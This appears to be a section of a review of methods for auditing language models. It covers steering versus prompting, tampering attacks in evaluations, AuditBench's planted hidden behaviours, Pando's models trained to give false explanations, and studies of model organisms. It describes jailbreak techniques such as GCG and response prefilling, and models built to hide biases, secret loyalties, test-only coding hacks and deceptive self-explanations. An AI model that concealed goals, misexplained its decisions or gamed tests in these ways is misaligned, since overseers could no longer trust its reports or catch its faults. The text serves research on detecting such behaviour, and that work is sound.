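### When users can only send text

A person using a closed model through a chat window can write prompts but cannot edit the model's activations. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that, with probability 1, no prompt produces exactly the internal state that steering produces. Only finitely many prompts exist up to a given length, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Steering moves an activation off one of these points, and the probability that it lands exactly on another is zero. The proof covers directions computed as the difference between two averages, such as the refusal direction. Even if someone chooses a vector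 to force a match at one token, the steered and prompted runs almost surely differ at the next.

In tests on three small models, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations worked on ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. In another experiment, a harmful request followed up to 64 examples of harmful questions and answers. With more examples, the model complied more often but its activations moved further from the steered ones, so the examples and steering led to similar outputs through different internal states.

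This is a good reason not to treat successful steering as proof that some prompt would also succeed. A prompt might still work, because an attacker only needs to reach some state that leads to harm, not the exact steered state. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt could come to a steered state, and their proof does not cover the rounding of numbers in compressed models. GCG's success on the dissociated Llama shows that text can sometimes exploit a weakness created for an internal push.

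A model can also have one kind of vulnerability without the other. Mishra and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 8B that had been through latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to keep refusing when its activations are altered. Forcing its reply to begin with "Here" never made it comply, while steering succeeded on 91% of requests. On the ordinary Llama 3 8B, forcing the first word succeeded on 93% of requests and steering on 99%. But the study tried only one very simple text attack and scored replies by matching phrases, so the trained model may still be vulnerable to better text attacks.

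Anyone can download a model with open weights and steer it, so the objection that users can only send text does not apply. Jiang and colleagues limit their claim to this setting and to auditors with internal access. A state that no prompt can reach is still a practical danger in open-weight models and in models whose weights someone steals.

Closed models may also be worth testing this way. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compare it to testing a building under heavier loads than it will ever carry. They took 65 versions of Llama 3 8B, trained with eight methods to forget hazardous biology, and tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks on inputs and six on the model's activations or weights. The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best input attack on 64 of the 65. AISI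 then ran an attack it had kept secret from the rest of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60.

Fine-tuning may therefore give a cautious estimate of what a new input attack could achieve, but it can be too cautious to be useful. It recovered more than 30 percentage points of accuracy from every method that had left the model's general abilities intact, so nearly every model would fail a test based on it. Attacks on activations are closer to the pushes that Jiang and colleagues used, and the success of these attacks correlated with that of the five input attacks. The evidence for jailbreaks is weaker. Che and colleagues had only nine models to compare and found no clear correlation between tampering attacks and the standard input attacks, although tampering did correlate with one multi-turn attack.

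### Finding a planted behaviour

An auditor often does not know what to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They combined two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to admit it, which gave 56 models. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent had 16 attempts per model with each set of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

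With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools used only inputs and outputs:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Having the model continue plain text, with no chat format | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

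For the three best tools, a helper model wrote a wide range of prompts and collected the replies. Without this helper, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The results therefore depend on both how well the researchers built each tool and what kind of access it used. Two of the best tools also need control over the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, which an ordinary chat window does not offer.

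Internal tools helped on some models but not others. Where researchers had planted the behaviour through documents describing it, and used the weaker training against confession, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by about four percentage points. The best internal tools included activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, eight with sparse autoencoder features and 14 with activation oracles. But it found the bias in 15 attempts with each of two tools that used only inputs and outputs.

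Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can provide useful evidence without helping the agent using it, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. For example, one model cheated on impossible coding problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. A sparse autoencoder detected features for competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never tested for cheating. A more capable agent might use such clues better, so the ranking of tools could change as agents improve.

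Tools limited to inputs and outputs can also fail completely. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers planted a loyalty that appeared only under particular conditions. Even when the auditor knew those conditions, five such techniques detected the loyalty 0% of the time unless the auditor also knew whom the model was loyal to. This shows that the success rates in *AuditBench* depend on how readily the planted behaviours appear, but it does not show that internal tools would have done better.

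### When the model's explanation is false

An internal tool is of little use if the model will explain what it is doing. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by training 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions with a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model decided whether to buy a car from ten details such as its colour and price. The rule was a decision tree that used one to four of these details. Some models learned to explain the true rule, some learned to give a convincing explanation based on unrelated details, and some learned no explanation.

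Zhong and colleagues first prove a limit on how much an internal tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2).

Here I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output adds about the model's decision beyond what the examples and the explanation provide. If I is 0.02, the largest possible gain is √0.01, or ten percentage points. If the explanation already reveals the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can help.

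In the experiment, a language model received ten of the target's decisions, worked out a rule and used it to predict other decisions. The table shows its accuracy when it also received the output of one tool. The last row gives the accuracy of a simple program that received only the ten decisions and the fact that the rule was a decision tree.

| Extra information | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
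|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| None, but searching decision trees | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

The logit lens converts an activation in the middle of the model directly into scores for output words. Gradients measure how much a small change to each detail would shift the decision, and relevance patching refines attribution patching. Gradients and relevance patching were the only internal methods that reliably helped. The model's own explanation was the most useful information when it was true, but a false explanation slightly lowered accuracy.

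When explanations were false, the tree-searching program was almost as accurate as the predictor with relevance patching, although it had no access to the model's internals. Some of the advantage of internal access could therefore come from making up for a predictor that used its ten examples poorly. The scores for identifying the details that the rule used are clearer evidence that the internals contain useful information. On models with no trained explanation, relevance patching scored 78.4%, the program 68.0%, and the language model with no tool 61.6%.

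Zhong and colleagues also examined why the other tools failed. Relevance patching scores depended mostly on whether a detail was part of the rule, while logit lens scores depended mostly on which detail it was. This reflects the difference between what a model represents and what it uses. Circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders also did poorly, but both relied on dictionaries made before the researchers planted the rules, so the dictionaries may have lacked good features for the rules.

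### Predicting what an edit will change

When researchers plant a rule in a model, they know the right answer, but natural behaviour may work differently. In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested tools that examine a model's internals on behaviour that nobody had planted, in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. An AI agent looked for surprising replies to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, in 26 of 30 replies, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 replies.

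These experiments provided questions with known answers. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. It could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15.

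None of the three tools improved the predictor's performance. The result was the same for a second target model and for predictors from OpenAI and Google. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

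Karvonen and colleagues did not allow patching, steering or edits to the prompt, because these would let the predictor run the experiment, or something close to it, instead of predicting its result. Their finding therefore applies to tools that read activations and not to causal methods. Some of the edits might also be impossible to predict by any means. Even so, the finding is a bad sign for using these tools where nobody can run the experiment, for example to find out whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested affected a model's behaviour.

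They also trained models to predict the effects of edits to their own prompts. The models improved until they were about as accurate as Opus 4.8. But a different model trained on the same data did equally well, so there was no sign that a model could use special knowledge of its own internal states.

### How planting a behaviour changes the test

Internal tools did better on some of the planted behaviours than on the natural ones, perhaps partly because of the planting itself. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a model's activations in ways that reveal the subject, even on unrelated text. An auditor can then succeed by noticing a concept unrelated to the text. The cause of a natural behaviour is often an ordinary part of the prompt, so it doesn't stand out.

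Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the training method affects how easy a planted quirk is to find. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in two models with about a billion parameters. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that the quirk appeared about equally often. The same quirk was still easier to find after some methods than others. They also trained new models on the replies of the first ones. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models but only 16.3% of the time in the new ones, possibly because training on another model's ordinary-looking replies left fewer unusual traces.

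Mixing unrelated text into the training data made a quirk harder for activation oracles to find in two of eight comparisons and easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. Benchmark designers therefore cannot assume that adding unrelated text makes a test realistic.

Planting a rule in a model can also make internal tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 of the models from *Pando* in *How to train your model organism*. Those models' chat quality was about 86% of the original model's, and their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from the original's. Wang and colleagues planted the same rules again by training on pairs of better and worse answers, which did much less damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Its poor results in *Pando* may therefore partly reflect damage to the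 models, though the evidence is a correlation and covers only one of the nine tools they tested.

The two distortions work in opposite directions, so researchers can't correct for them by assuming that planted behaviours are easier to find. They could make the comparison more convincing by planting the same behaviour in several ways and checking that the models otherwise work normally.

### What each method can establish

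The methods also provide different information. An input attack can prove that a safeguard failed but not explain why, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes. None of the comparisons above used all three of patching, attribution graphs and input searches on the same models, so the table also draws on evidence from earlier sections.

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | What a positive result proves | What a negative result proves | Predecessor states it cannot reach |
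|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes and other activation readers | Activations, and labelled examples for a probe | A score or description of a state | For a probe tested on new data, that the state helps predict the output, not that it causes it | Only that this reader found no signal where it looked | States at layers or tokens it does not read, or unlike those in its training data |
| Activation patching and ablation | Access to internals, and a second prompt for patching | The effect of a chosen state or component on the output | That the change affects the output on the tested prompts | That this change alone has little effect there, though a backup may have compensated | States that do not occur on the tested prompts, and causes that need several changes at once |
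| Steering and bounded latent attacks | Access to internals, and a direction or gradients | A push that changes the output | That a push of this size can cause harm, not that a prompt can | Only that the pushes tried within the limit failed | States that need a larger push, or a push at an untested layer |
| Attribution graphs | Access to internals, a trained dictionary and a chosen output | A map of features that contributed to the output | That the features explain part of the output in the substitute model, which interventions can then test in the original | Very little, because the dictionary may lack the relevant features | States hidden in error nodes, inactive features, and the causes of attention patterns |
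| Iterative adversarial attacks | Repeated queries and a judge, plus gradients for GCG | An input that makes the model fail | That this input can lead to an unsafe output, if the judge is right | Only that this search failed | States that no text can produce, and states reached only by inputs the search never tries |
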